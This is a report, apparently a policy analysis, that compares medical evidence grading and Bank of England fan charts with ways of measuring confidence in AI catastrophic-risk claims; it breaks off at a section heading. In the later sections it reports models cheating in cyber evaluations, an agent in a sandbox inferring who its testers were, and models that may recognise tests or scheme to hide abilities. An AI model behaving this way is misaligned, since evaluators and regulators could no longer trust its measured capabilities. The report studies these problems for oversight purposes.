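Medicine does have a widely used evidence grade, but it came from researchers and authors of treatment guidelines, who began developing it in 2000. The system, called GRADE, rates how certain people should be about an estimate, apart from how large the estimated effect is. It has four levels:

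| Certainty | How the true effect compares with the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | Very likely to be close |
| Moderate | Probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | May well be substantially different |
| Very low | Probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", and evidence from other studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons: the studies were prone to bias, their results conflict, their patients or outcomes differ from the ones in question, the estimate is imprecise, or unfavorable studies have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the effect appeared even though the likely biases would have hidden it.

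For example, several randomized trials might together suggest that a drug prevents 20% of strokes. Reviewers start by rating the certainty of this evidence "high". They take off one level for bias because many patients dropped out, and another for imprecision because the trials included few strokes. The estimate is still 20%, but the certainty is now "low".

The certainty rating isn't completely separate from the size of the effect, because a very large effect can raise the rating. Bias can easily produce a small apparent benefit but is less likely to account for a very large one.

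In one study, raters agreed more closely on the quality of evidence when they worked through GRADE's steps than when they gave an overall impression. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, asked 25 trained raters to judge the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the steps. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the steps raised the agreement between two raters from 0.31 to 0.66 among students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the group that develops GRADE. Agreement may be lower in everyday use, because all the raters had been trained and some of GRADE's developers took part in the research.

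Raters can agree on a grade and still be wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested whether estimates with better grades were more likely to stay largely unchanged in later studies, and found that the grades predicted this poorly (*The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*). GRADE therefore has a much better record of making judgments consistent than of making them well calibrated.

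### AI has no equivalent of a drug trial

When the FDA decides whether a drug works, its reviewers draw their own conclusion from data that the company collected by methods the agency recognizes. The FDA also urges companies to discuss their plans with it well before the main trials. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, choose most of their own tests and judge the results themselves, and no regulator could yet name a standard experiment that would show a low risk of catastrophe.

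The main obstacle is measuring the outcome. Researchers testing a heart drug can count heart attacks, but nobody can give a model to a random half of the world's countries and count the disasters. Developers can run smaller randomized studies. For example, they can give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well each group plans a dangerous experiment. Like tumor shrinkage, the result is a surrogate for the outcome people care about. Doctors can check a surrogate against later deaths, but AI developers have no series of catastrophes to check theirs against.

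Drug trials are much better at showing benefits than at ruling out rare harms. A trial of 1,000 patients has about a 61% chance of missing a side effect that kills 1 in 2,000 (0.9995 to the 1,000th power). The FDA warns in its draft that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small or too short to show that the drug is safe. The agency can keep monitoring a drug after approval and withdraw it if patients are harmed, but that approach works poorly for a harm that happens all at once.

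Another problem from drug trials already affects AI. Companies sometimes try to show that a new drug is about as good as an existing one. The FDA points out that a successful result could mean that both drugs worked in the trial or that neither did, so it gives such results more weight when earlier trials have shown that the existing drug has a large and consistent effect. A developer that calls its new model about as safe as its last one is making the same kind of argument, which is only as reassuring as the evidence about the older model.

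The FDA's two-column table would transfer easily to AI. For Anthropic's February verdict on automated research, the left column would have listed the weak tests and the small staff survey, and the right column would have listed the verdict, "very low", and the reasons for it.

GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating would be more useful to AI regulators than the ratings themselves. Nearly all evidence about AI catastrophes is indirect, so honest reviewers would probably rate most claims "low" or "very low", and a regulator could hardly tell developers apart by their ratings. But a developer whose rating was lowered because its test results conflicted needs to find out why, while one whose rating was lowered because its tests didn't resemble real use needs different tests.

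## What did central-bank fan charts achieve, and why did the Bank of England turn away from them?

Inflation forecasts are much easier to check against what happens later than evidence grades are, because a new inflation figure comes out every month. Since 1996 the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which use shaded bands to show how likely different rates of inflation are. Over the past two decades the probabilities for inflation have been about right, but the public has largely ignored the charts. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them in his 2024 review for the Bank, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. The Bank kept the charts, but by late 2025 it had stopped using them to show which way its policymakers thought the risks leaned.

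### Reading the fan

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets UK interest rates and aims for 2% inflation. Interest rates take a long time to affect prices, so the committee needs a forecast.

From 1993 the Bank published its forecast as a line surrounded by a shaded area based on the average size of past errors. In 1998 Britton, Fisher and Whitley wrote in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers had concentrated on the line, and that many had mistaken the edges of the shaded area for the highest and lowest possible values. The Bank actually expected inflation to fall outside the area almost half the time.

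The fan chart replaced this design in February 1996. At any date, inflation has a 10% chance of falling in the darkest band. Each pair of paler bands around it adds another 10%, until the fan covers 90% of the probability. The bands widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. The Bank leaves the last 10% blank, so inflation should fall outside the fan about one time in ten.

The curve behind the fan is a two-piece normal distribution. It consists of halves of two bell curves with different widths, joined at the peak. The peak, or mode, is the most likely rate of inflation, *m*. The spread is *s1* below the mode and *s2* above it. The height of the curve at any rate *x* is:

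- below the mode, A × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2*s1*²)
- above the mode, A × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2*s2*²)

A is √(2/π) / (*s1* + *s2*), which makes the total probability 100%. The chance that inflation exceeds the mode is then *s2* / (*s1* + *s2*), and the mean is *m* + √(2/π) × (*s2* − *s1*), or roughly *m* + 0.8 × (*s2* − *s1*).

Suppose the mode is 2.0%, *s1* is 1.0 and *s2* is 1.5:

| Quantity | Result |
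|---|---|
| Most likely inflation | 2.0% |
| Chance of inflation above 2% | 60% (1.5 / 2.5) |
| Mean inflation | about 2.4% (2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5) |
| Chance of inflation above 4% | about 11% |
| Chance of inflation below 0% | about 2% |

Inflation is about six times as likely to end up above 4% as below 0%, even though both rates are equally far from the central forecast (the mode) of 2.0%. Someone who saw only the central forecast would expect inflation to be on target.

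Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to the Bank's use of the mode as its central forecast because the mode understates average inflation when the risks lean upward. Choosing the mode makes sense only if every miss is equally bad, whether by a tenth of a point or five points.

The mode doesn't show how probable a rare disaster is. The most likely number of AI catastrophes next year is zero whether the chance of one is 10% or one in a million, so a developer could truthfully report "no catastrophe" as its central forecast in either case.

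### How the committee set the width and the skew

The committee started with a fan width based on the Bank's past forecast errors. It originally used errors from the previous ten years, and later all errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020 because of the pandemic. Members could then widen or narrow the fan if they thought the future was more or less uncertain than the past. Bernanke found that they rarely did. They more often adjusted the skew, the difference between the fan's two sides.

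Britton and colleagues give an example from 1997, when several building societies (lenders owned by their customers) became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought they were much more likely to exceed that amount than to fall short of it.

To turn such a worry into a skew, staff ran an economic model with the alternative assumption to see how much inflation changed. The committee then decided how likely the alternative was. If higher spending would add 1 percentage point to inflation and had a 20% chance of happening, that risk raised the mean 0.2 points above the mode. Staff added up these effects for all the main risks and chose *s1* and *s2* to match the total. For a gap of 0.2 points, *s2* must exceed *s1* by about 0.25.

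The same arithmetic works for AI. It raised developer B's estimate from 1% to 1.9% by accounting for a 10% chance that the tests were unsound. Anthropic could have published such a calculation with its August rating of "low".

Britton and colleagues expected the process to leave an explicit account of every judgment behind the fan chart. Bernanke saw little sign of such rigor when he sat in on the committee's meetings in late 2023. He wrote that the committee's adjustments "appear to have little or no explicit grounding in data". Requiring people to state their uncertainty in numbers does not ensure that they work out those numbers carefully.

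### Were the probabilities right?

Once the inflation figure is published, a statistician can calculate its percentile in the forecast, called the probability integral transform. In the example above, the forecast gave an 81% chance that inflation would be below 3.5%, so an outcome of 3.5% has a value of 0.81.

One percentile reveals very little. Over many forecasts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. If they don't, the pattern shows what is wrong:

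| Where the percentiles gather | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Near the middle | The bands are too wide |
| Near both ends | The bands are too narrow |
| Near 1 | The forecasts are too low |
| Near 0 | The forecasts are too high |

Early tests found that the Bank's central forecasts were unbiased but its uncertainty bands were much too wide. One likely reason is that inflation became much steadier after 1994, while the bands still reflected forecast errors from more volatile years. The Bank was therefore underconfident at first. A developer that always reported enormous uncertainty would also give its regulator very little useful information, though people tend to worry less about underconfidence than overconfidence.

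Evidence about calibration builds up slowly, even when results arrive steadily. For forecasts two years ahead, the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* had only 22 charts to compare with outcomes, the last of them from May 2003. Outcomes should fall outside a perfectly calibrated 90% fan about two times in 22. But a fan that covered only 80% of outcomes would still have about a 15% chance of missing no more than twice. This calculation treats the 22 results as independent, but charts published three months apart cover mostly the same two years, so one oil shock can push outcomes outside several fans in a row.

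The record is now much longer. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the charts against results from 2004 to early 2025. That period includes the financial crisis, the pandemic and the high inflation of 2021 to 2023. The inflation fans were well calibrated. The fans for economic growth failed two of three versions of the test, passing only the one that gave most weight to the near future. (Three of the seven researchers worked at the Bank, and they were still refining their own models.)

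The team also compared the fans with purely statistical forecasts. The fans were generally more accurate for inflation, but the statistical forecasts did better on extreme outcomes for growth. The comparison doesn't show whether the committee's skew helped, because the inflation fans' advantage may have come entirely from a better central forecast.

Good calibration over 20 years did not prevent a very large error when inflation passed 11% in October 2022. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, attributes most of the Bank's worst miss to energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and to other global factors. Nearly everyone else missed these too. Bernanke compared the Bank with six other central banks and found its accuracy "in the middle of the pack". *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were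 still accurate relative to common benchmarks.

That is a fair defense of the Bank, but it should worry an AI regulator, because comparing central banks won't reveal an error they all make. Frontier developers use similar methods to build and test similar models, so they could all be overconfident and each would still look normal beside its competitors.

### Bernanke's case against the charts

The Bank commissioned the review in May 2023, after its worst forecast errors, and announced in July that Bernanke would lead it. He and his team held about 60 interviews with policymakers, staff, journalists, investors and others. He praised the charts' "distinguished history" but recommended eliminating them.

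Bernanke also criticized the committee for not systematically adjusting the fan charts together. If the committee thinks an oil shock could push inflation up, for example, it should usually also expect weaker growth, so a change to one fan should change the others. Doing this properly would take hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke considered impractical.

He thought past errors were a defensible starting point for setting the width of the fan. But they don't account for changes in the economy, the kinds of shock that hit it, or how the Bank makes its forecasts. This problem would be much worse for AI developers, because each new model can differ a lot from the ones that produced the record of past errors.

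The charts also had a small audience, and news reports rarely showed them. Most of the journalists and market participants that Bernanke's team interviewed said the charts did little to communicate uncertainty. The charts were meant to stop readers from fixating on the central line, and on this evidence they failed to do so.

Sometimes the committee did not believe its own central forecast. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills. Hardly anyone expected that assumption to hold, but the Bank's practice was to include only announced policies. The fan around such a forecast shows how uncertain the outcome would be if the assumption held, even when few people expect it to. Similarly, a developer could report a narrow range for a risk on the assumption that all its safeguards are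 running, while its own engineers expect some of them to fail.

Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace the charts with a regular section on uncertainty. The section would show the Bank's past errors, explain the recent ones, describe the risks in words and refer to published scenarios.

### Scenarios instead of probabilities

A scenario is a forecast that depends on a stated assumption, such as energy prices being 20% higher than expected. The Bank can change an assumption about events or about how the economy works, then work out what would happen to inflation and how the Bank might respond.

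Bernanke argued that scenarios help policymakers compare options and see how badly a decision would turn out if they were wrong about something important. Publishing the scenarios also lets outsiders see how the Bank would react to bad news. Readers can learn from a fan chart that inflation has an 11% chance of exceeding 4%, but not what might cause that or how the Bank would respond.

Some economists had doubts. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from people who follow the Bank closely. One contributor, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price, warned that basing interest-rate guidance on scenarios might raise the extra return investors demand for holding UK assets.

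Taylor's objection is more relevant to AI. He supports publishing scenarios but notes that they can't supply a probability distribution. They also need a central forecast to depart from, even if the Bank doesn't publish it. Removing the chart doesn't remove the uncertainty: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He thinks removing it could make the forecasts look more precise than they are, which would hurt the Bank's credibility when it makes normal errors.

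A scenario without a probability also cannot be scored. If the Bank publishes a scenario with 6% inflation and inflation then reaches 6%, nobody can judge whether the Bank was right, because it never said how likely that was. A developer could publish a frightening scenario and a reassuring one, and later point to whichever came closer.

The number of possible scenarios can also grow quickly. In April 2026 the Bank considered three paths for energy prices and three degrees of knock-on effect on wages and other prices, and it published three of the nine combinations. Five uncertainties at three levels each would produce 243. A company choosing which scenarios to publish about its own product would be tempted to pick the favourable ones.

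Taylor suggests giving readers some guidance on probabilities. The Bank's staff could do this for the energy prices in the most severe April scenario, which they placed at about the 95th percentile based on the prices of oil and gas options. There is no comparable market for AI catastrophes, so a developer would have to rely on judgment.

### What the Bank changed

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it came out, but did not drop the charts. In October 2025, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep them "for now". It would base them only on past errors, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words.

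The following month, Governor Andrew Bailey's *Monetary Policy Press Conference Opening Remarks* (2025) presented a new format with detailed scenarios alongside the central forecast. In January 2026 the Bank published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), its first evaluation of this kind, to learn from past forecasts.

The Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast in its *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026, because war in the Middle East had made energy prices so uncertain. Taylor could recall only one earlier time the Bank had done without a central forecast, in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The Bank resumed its central forecast in the July 2026 report and published two scenarios beside it.

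The *Monetary Policy Report* for November 2026 has the same structure. The Bank expects inflation to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027, and its scenarios cover even higher energy prices and weaker demand. The report still includes fan charts, which have no skew.

The European Central Bank has a similar arrangement, in which staff publish symmetrical fan charts based on past errors. The US Federal Reserve asks each of its policymakers how uncertain they are and which way the risks lean, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. When Bernanke wrote, the central banks of Sweden, Canada and New Zealand published no fan charts.

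Removing the committee's judgment made the British charts easier to interpret, because the width now shows only how wrong the Bank's forecasts have usually been. But the charts no longer show how far the risks lean to one side. In November 2022 the Bank's deputy governor Dave Ramsden, as quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, called the "historically large skew" the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation. In July 2026 the committee wrote that the risks were "tilted to the upside", which could mean that the average of the possible outcomes was 0.1 percentage points above the central forecast or a full point above it.

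Taylor thinks the old charts got a bad reputation mostly because of what went into them. He says the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and the Bank mixed statistics with improvised judgments. The Bank could fix both problems and still publish numbers, for example by basing the fan on past forecast errors and printing the committee's own estimate of the skew separately, with reasons.

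### What AI developers could copy

A fan chart for catastrophic risk would have no record of past errors to set its width and no regular outcomes to test it against. The Bank's fan also leaves out the most extreme 10% of outcomes, which matter most in a report about catastrophes.

Developers make other forecasts that can be checked within months. The EU code already asks them to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of capability. They could also forecast how well their next model will do on a hacking test, or how many serious incidents they will record in the next six months. Regulators could then calculate percentiles, as economists do for inflation forecasts.

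A developer that made ten such forecasts for each of three models a year would have 30 results in the first year, more than the Bank had for its two-year forecasts after five years of charts. These would provide less evidence than 30 independent results, because a model that is better than expected in general will beat most of its ten forecasts.

Incident counts would need an adjustment like the one the Bank already makes when it studies its forecast errors. Its staff put actual energy prices into the old models to see how much of the error remains. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 incidents assuming 100 million users, but has 30 incidents and 200 million users. With the right number of users, it would have forecast 20, so unexpected growth accounts for half of the 20 extra incidents and the other half need another explanation. The count also depends on how thoroughly the developer searches.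 Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one, and a less thorough company might have found fewer and appeared to have a better record.

The Bank's experience suggests caution in treating good scores on these forecasts as evidence that a developer's estimates of catastrophe are reliable. The same committee, using the same method, produced well-calibrated fans for inflation and worse ones for growth. Forecasting test scores and estimating the chance of a catastrophe are much less alike than forecasting inflation and growth. A regulator could more safely draw a conclusion from bad scores. If a developer's 90% ranges for its own test results contain the outcome only half the time, its narrow range for the chance of a catastrophe deserves little trust.

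## Can confidence in an AI risk claim be measured?

Central banks learn how good their forecasts are by comparing them with what later happens. Waiting for a catastrophe to check an estimate of AI risk would be unacceptable, so a measure of confidence has to come from the evidence behind the estimate. Statisticians can calculate how much luck may have affected a test result, but the chance that the test misses the danger altogether, which is often the larger doubt, has to be judged. Researchers have tried to combine all these doubts into one number, but so far their attempts have been better at finding weak steps in an argument than at showing how safe a model is.

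### What zero successes can prove

If a model fails all 30 of its independent attempts at a dangerous hacking task, its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. That figure is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

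| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts. Even 1% isn't very reassuring if an attacker can fail without consequence. Someone who can try 300 times at a 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

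These bounds require independent attempts, and many evaluations don't have them. The 300 attempts might be ten tries at each of 30 tasks. If a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, the other nine tries add very little. A common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tries per task and *r* is the correlation between tries at the same task:

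| Correlation between tries | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A developer that reports "no successes in 300 attempts" could therefore have evidence for a bound of 1% or of nearly 10%. The results can't show which bound applies, because a string of failures contains no information about the correlation. Testers have to estimate it from easier tasks or other models. Different tasks can also be related, for example if all 30 depend on one skill that the model lacks.

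### Current statistical guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to this problem in February 2026. The guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), recommends using explicit statistical models to analyze test results. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on all similar questions.

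The two need different error bars. Let *b* be the variance in difficulty between questions, *w* the variance between runs of the same question, *n* the number of questions and *k* the number of runs of each. The standard error is √(*w*/*nk*) for benchmark accuracy and √(*b*/*n* + *w*/*nk*) for generalized accuracy. For an invented test with 100 questions, an average score of 70%, *b* = 0.12 and *w* = 0.09, the 95% margins are:

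| Runs of each question | Margin for these 100 questions | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.9 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.9 points | ±7.0 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±6.8 points |

More runs can make the first margin as small as the tester likes, but only more questions can bring the second much below 6.8 points. Attackers won't limit themselves to the test questions, so the second margin is the relevant one for a risk claim. A developer could honestly report the first margin instead and appear about ten times more certain than if it had reported the second.

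NIST's researchers applied their methods to 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmarks' own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. The researchers' preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It usually gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions.

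The method also shows differences in consistency that an average score does not. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but they tended to get the same questions right every time on one set and were more erratic on individual questions in the other. This matters for misuse because an attacker gains more from retrying a task that a model sometimes solves than one it always fails.

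The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on the same problem. In 2025 it introduced HiBayES, a Bayesian method for evaluations with small samples and grouped results, such as several attempts at each task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a newer tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the tool cut 57% to 97% of planned trials in nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It is slower to stop testing weak models, for which a rare success matters most.

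These are non-binding tools and advice. NIST also drafted practices for automated benchmark tests and took comments on them until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes their adoption as voluntary.

### Doubts that more trials cannot remove

All of these methods take the test as given, so they leave structural uncertainty untouched.

Weak elicitation is the easiest example to demonstrate. Testers usually limit how much computing an AI agent can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. It warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers who rely on tests with low limits risk underestimating what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An upper bound of 1%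 therefore applies only at the limit the testers used, and a criminal group or a government might use far more computing.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model would need to recognize a test in order to hide an ability from its testers, though this experiment doesn't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it had worked out.

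Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and an agent that finds the answer in a badly secured file may score higher than its hacking skill justifies. A reader who knows only that a test has flaws can't always tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

A saturated benchmark, on which models score close to 100%, can have tiny error bars because nearly every run gives the same answer. But it no longer shows how capable the models are, which was part of the problem with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research.

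Test results are also an imperfect guide to real harm. Whether a model's hacking skill leads to damage depends on who uses it, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST on its draft, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. Its preliminary findings are consistent with field reports that AI agents perform differently in real use than on benchmarks.

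### Adding the chance of being wrong

Structural uncertainty is hard to measure, but it is easy to show what it would do to a risk estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The overall probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

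Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The same reasoning raised developer B's estimate from 1% to 1.9%. Suppose a developer's tests indicate a 1% risk, but there is a 10% chance that the tests are unsound, in which case the risk would be 20%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the tests are unsound.

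The developer could respond by adding safeguards until its tests indicate a risk of only 0.01%. If the chance that the tests are unsound and the risk in that case stay the same, the total falls only to about 2.0%. Halving the chance of unsound tests instead, from 10% to 5%, would lower the total slightly more, to 1.95%. A regulator who looked only at the tested figure would reward the added safeguards for cutting that figure a hundredfold and overlook the greater benefit of making the tests more reliable.

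Neither the 10% nor the 20% comes from data, and the answer depends heavily on both:

| Chance the tests are unsound | Total if the risk is then 5% | Total if it is then 20% | Total if it is then 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The table is still useful if there is a risk limit to meet. If the acceptable risk is 2% and the risk with unsound tests would be 20%, the developer has to show that the chance that its tests are unsound is below about 5%. Reviewers can argue about that claim more productively than about whether the overall risk is "low".

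Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of an error in an argument by breaking it into its background theory, the specific model built on that theory, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate. For a hacking test, the theory might be that test scores predict success in real attacks, the model might be the choice of tasks, and the calculations might include the scoring. If a reviewer puts the chances that these are adequate at 95%, 95% and 99.7%, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound.

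Medicine provides some evidence on how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a minimum, since many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. AI risk reports have no comparable record yet, but they probably contain at least as many errors as medical papers because their methods are so new.

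Ord and colleagues accept that an unknown error could generally make the true risk lower just as well as higher, but when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is nearly that reliable. Adjusting for unknown errors matters much less for moderate risks, where errors in both directions are plausible.

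Any argument could be flawed, but adding a second, independent one helps a great deal. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%, and the 2.9% above falls to about 1.2%. Two hacking tests are not independent if a model can recognize them as tests, but a test and a study of real attacks come closer.

### Seven steps at 99.3%

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim, for example that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is often stated without a confidence level, so readers have to work out how sure to be. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how sure to be about a small part of a safety case.

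Their fragment concerns new kinds of cyberattack that nobody can test for in advance. The developer claims that it could detect such an attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the company shuts the model down within one more day. Each claim has its own evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, such as that an emergency drill resembled a real emergency. The argument also assumes that the steps follow one another without delay. The conclusion needs all seven of these parts.

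They combined the parts with two methods from Assurance 2.0, a system for building and checking safety cases. The product method multiplies the probabilities together, which is correct if the parts are independent. For 95% confidence overall, with the same confidence *p* in each part:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27%

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 1:

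1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.29%

This second result is a minimum that holds even if the parts are related, because the chance that at least one fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. The methods agree closely when confidence is high and separate when it is low:

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
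| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

Barrett and colleagues used more ordinary values in one example, including 60% for detecting every new attack within a day. The product method gave 20%, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify 99.3% confidence in some of these parts. For the last step, 99.3% would mean that executives fail to switch off a profitable model on time in only about one emergency in 140. A full safety case is also much longer, and if it had 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%.

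These totals measure the chance that every part of the argument holds, so a low total doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous. If the company took eight days to shut the model down, its claim would be false, but there might be no harm. To turn confidence in the argument into a risk estimate, someone still has to judge the risk if the argument fails, as in the formula from Ord and colleagues.

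The arithmetic also penalizes thoroughness, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. A developer that spells out its assumptions therefore scores worse than one that leaves them unstated. Assurance 2.0 allows people to adjust the figures by hand for this reason, and says that the figures mean little in absolute terms and are best used to compare versions of an argument. A regulator that set a minimum score would give developers a reason to write vaguer safety cases.

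Backups can legitimately raise the total. If two monitoring systems each catch 90% of attacks and fail independently, together they catch 99%. The seven-part fragment has no backups.

A high probability can also come mostly from what reviewers believed before they saw the evidence. A test that raises their confidence in a claim from 88% to 90% contributes almost nothing, while one that raises it from 30% to 90% contributes a lot. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares belief before and after the evidence. A developer's statement of "90% confidence" would be more informative if it also gave the earlier figure.

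### Asking fifty copies of a language model

The Delphi method is a common way to collect the probabilities for each part. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini.

Fifty simulated experts shared 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and each gave a probability for the same event. If the standard deviation of their answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise the experts saw the results and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final answer was a weighted average that gave more weight to experts whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

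The researchers tested the simulated panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, but it also gave less extreme probabilities. That makes the result less impressive, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" answers, without knowing which events are more likely to happen.

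The team then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a published example of a cyber safety case. The panel put seven at 62% to 73%, including that companies have reasons not to shut a model down. It put the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the training testers use to bring out its abilities, at 19%. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 points.

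That stability is a weak reason for confidence. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, as Anthropic's 16 surveyed employees might. The weighting also favors experts who don't change their minds, whether or not they are right. Far better models now exist and may forecast more accurately, but there is still no set of resolved questions about AI catastrophes to test them on.

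### Modeling the path to harm

Quantitative risk models are meant to estimate the harm itself, not just confidence in an argument. Modelers typically break a scenario into steps, give each step a range of probabilities and simulate the whole path thousands of times. The EU code calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods for this, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no agreement on what those are. The paper, partly by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

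The experts expected the field to need several models for each risk. We have more reason to trust an answer when models with different assumptions agree on it, and any disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage but still agree on which safeguard would prevent the most damage.

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. If an attack requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it works about 3% of the time when the steps are independent but 50% of the time when they all succeed or fail together. Modeling the connections properly takes a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 possible pairs.

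The workshop also concluded that many of today's methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because each covers only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound is acceptable for choosing between safeguards, but a regulator who wants to know whether a risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

Model checking is one of the least developed parts of AI risk modeling. Modelers have no past catastrophes to compare their results with, but they can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters less. A model that passes this check is less fragile, but it could still be wrong.

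### What one model's intervals contain

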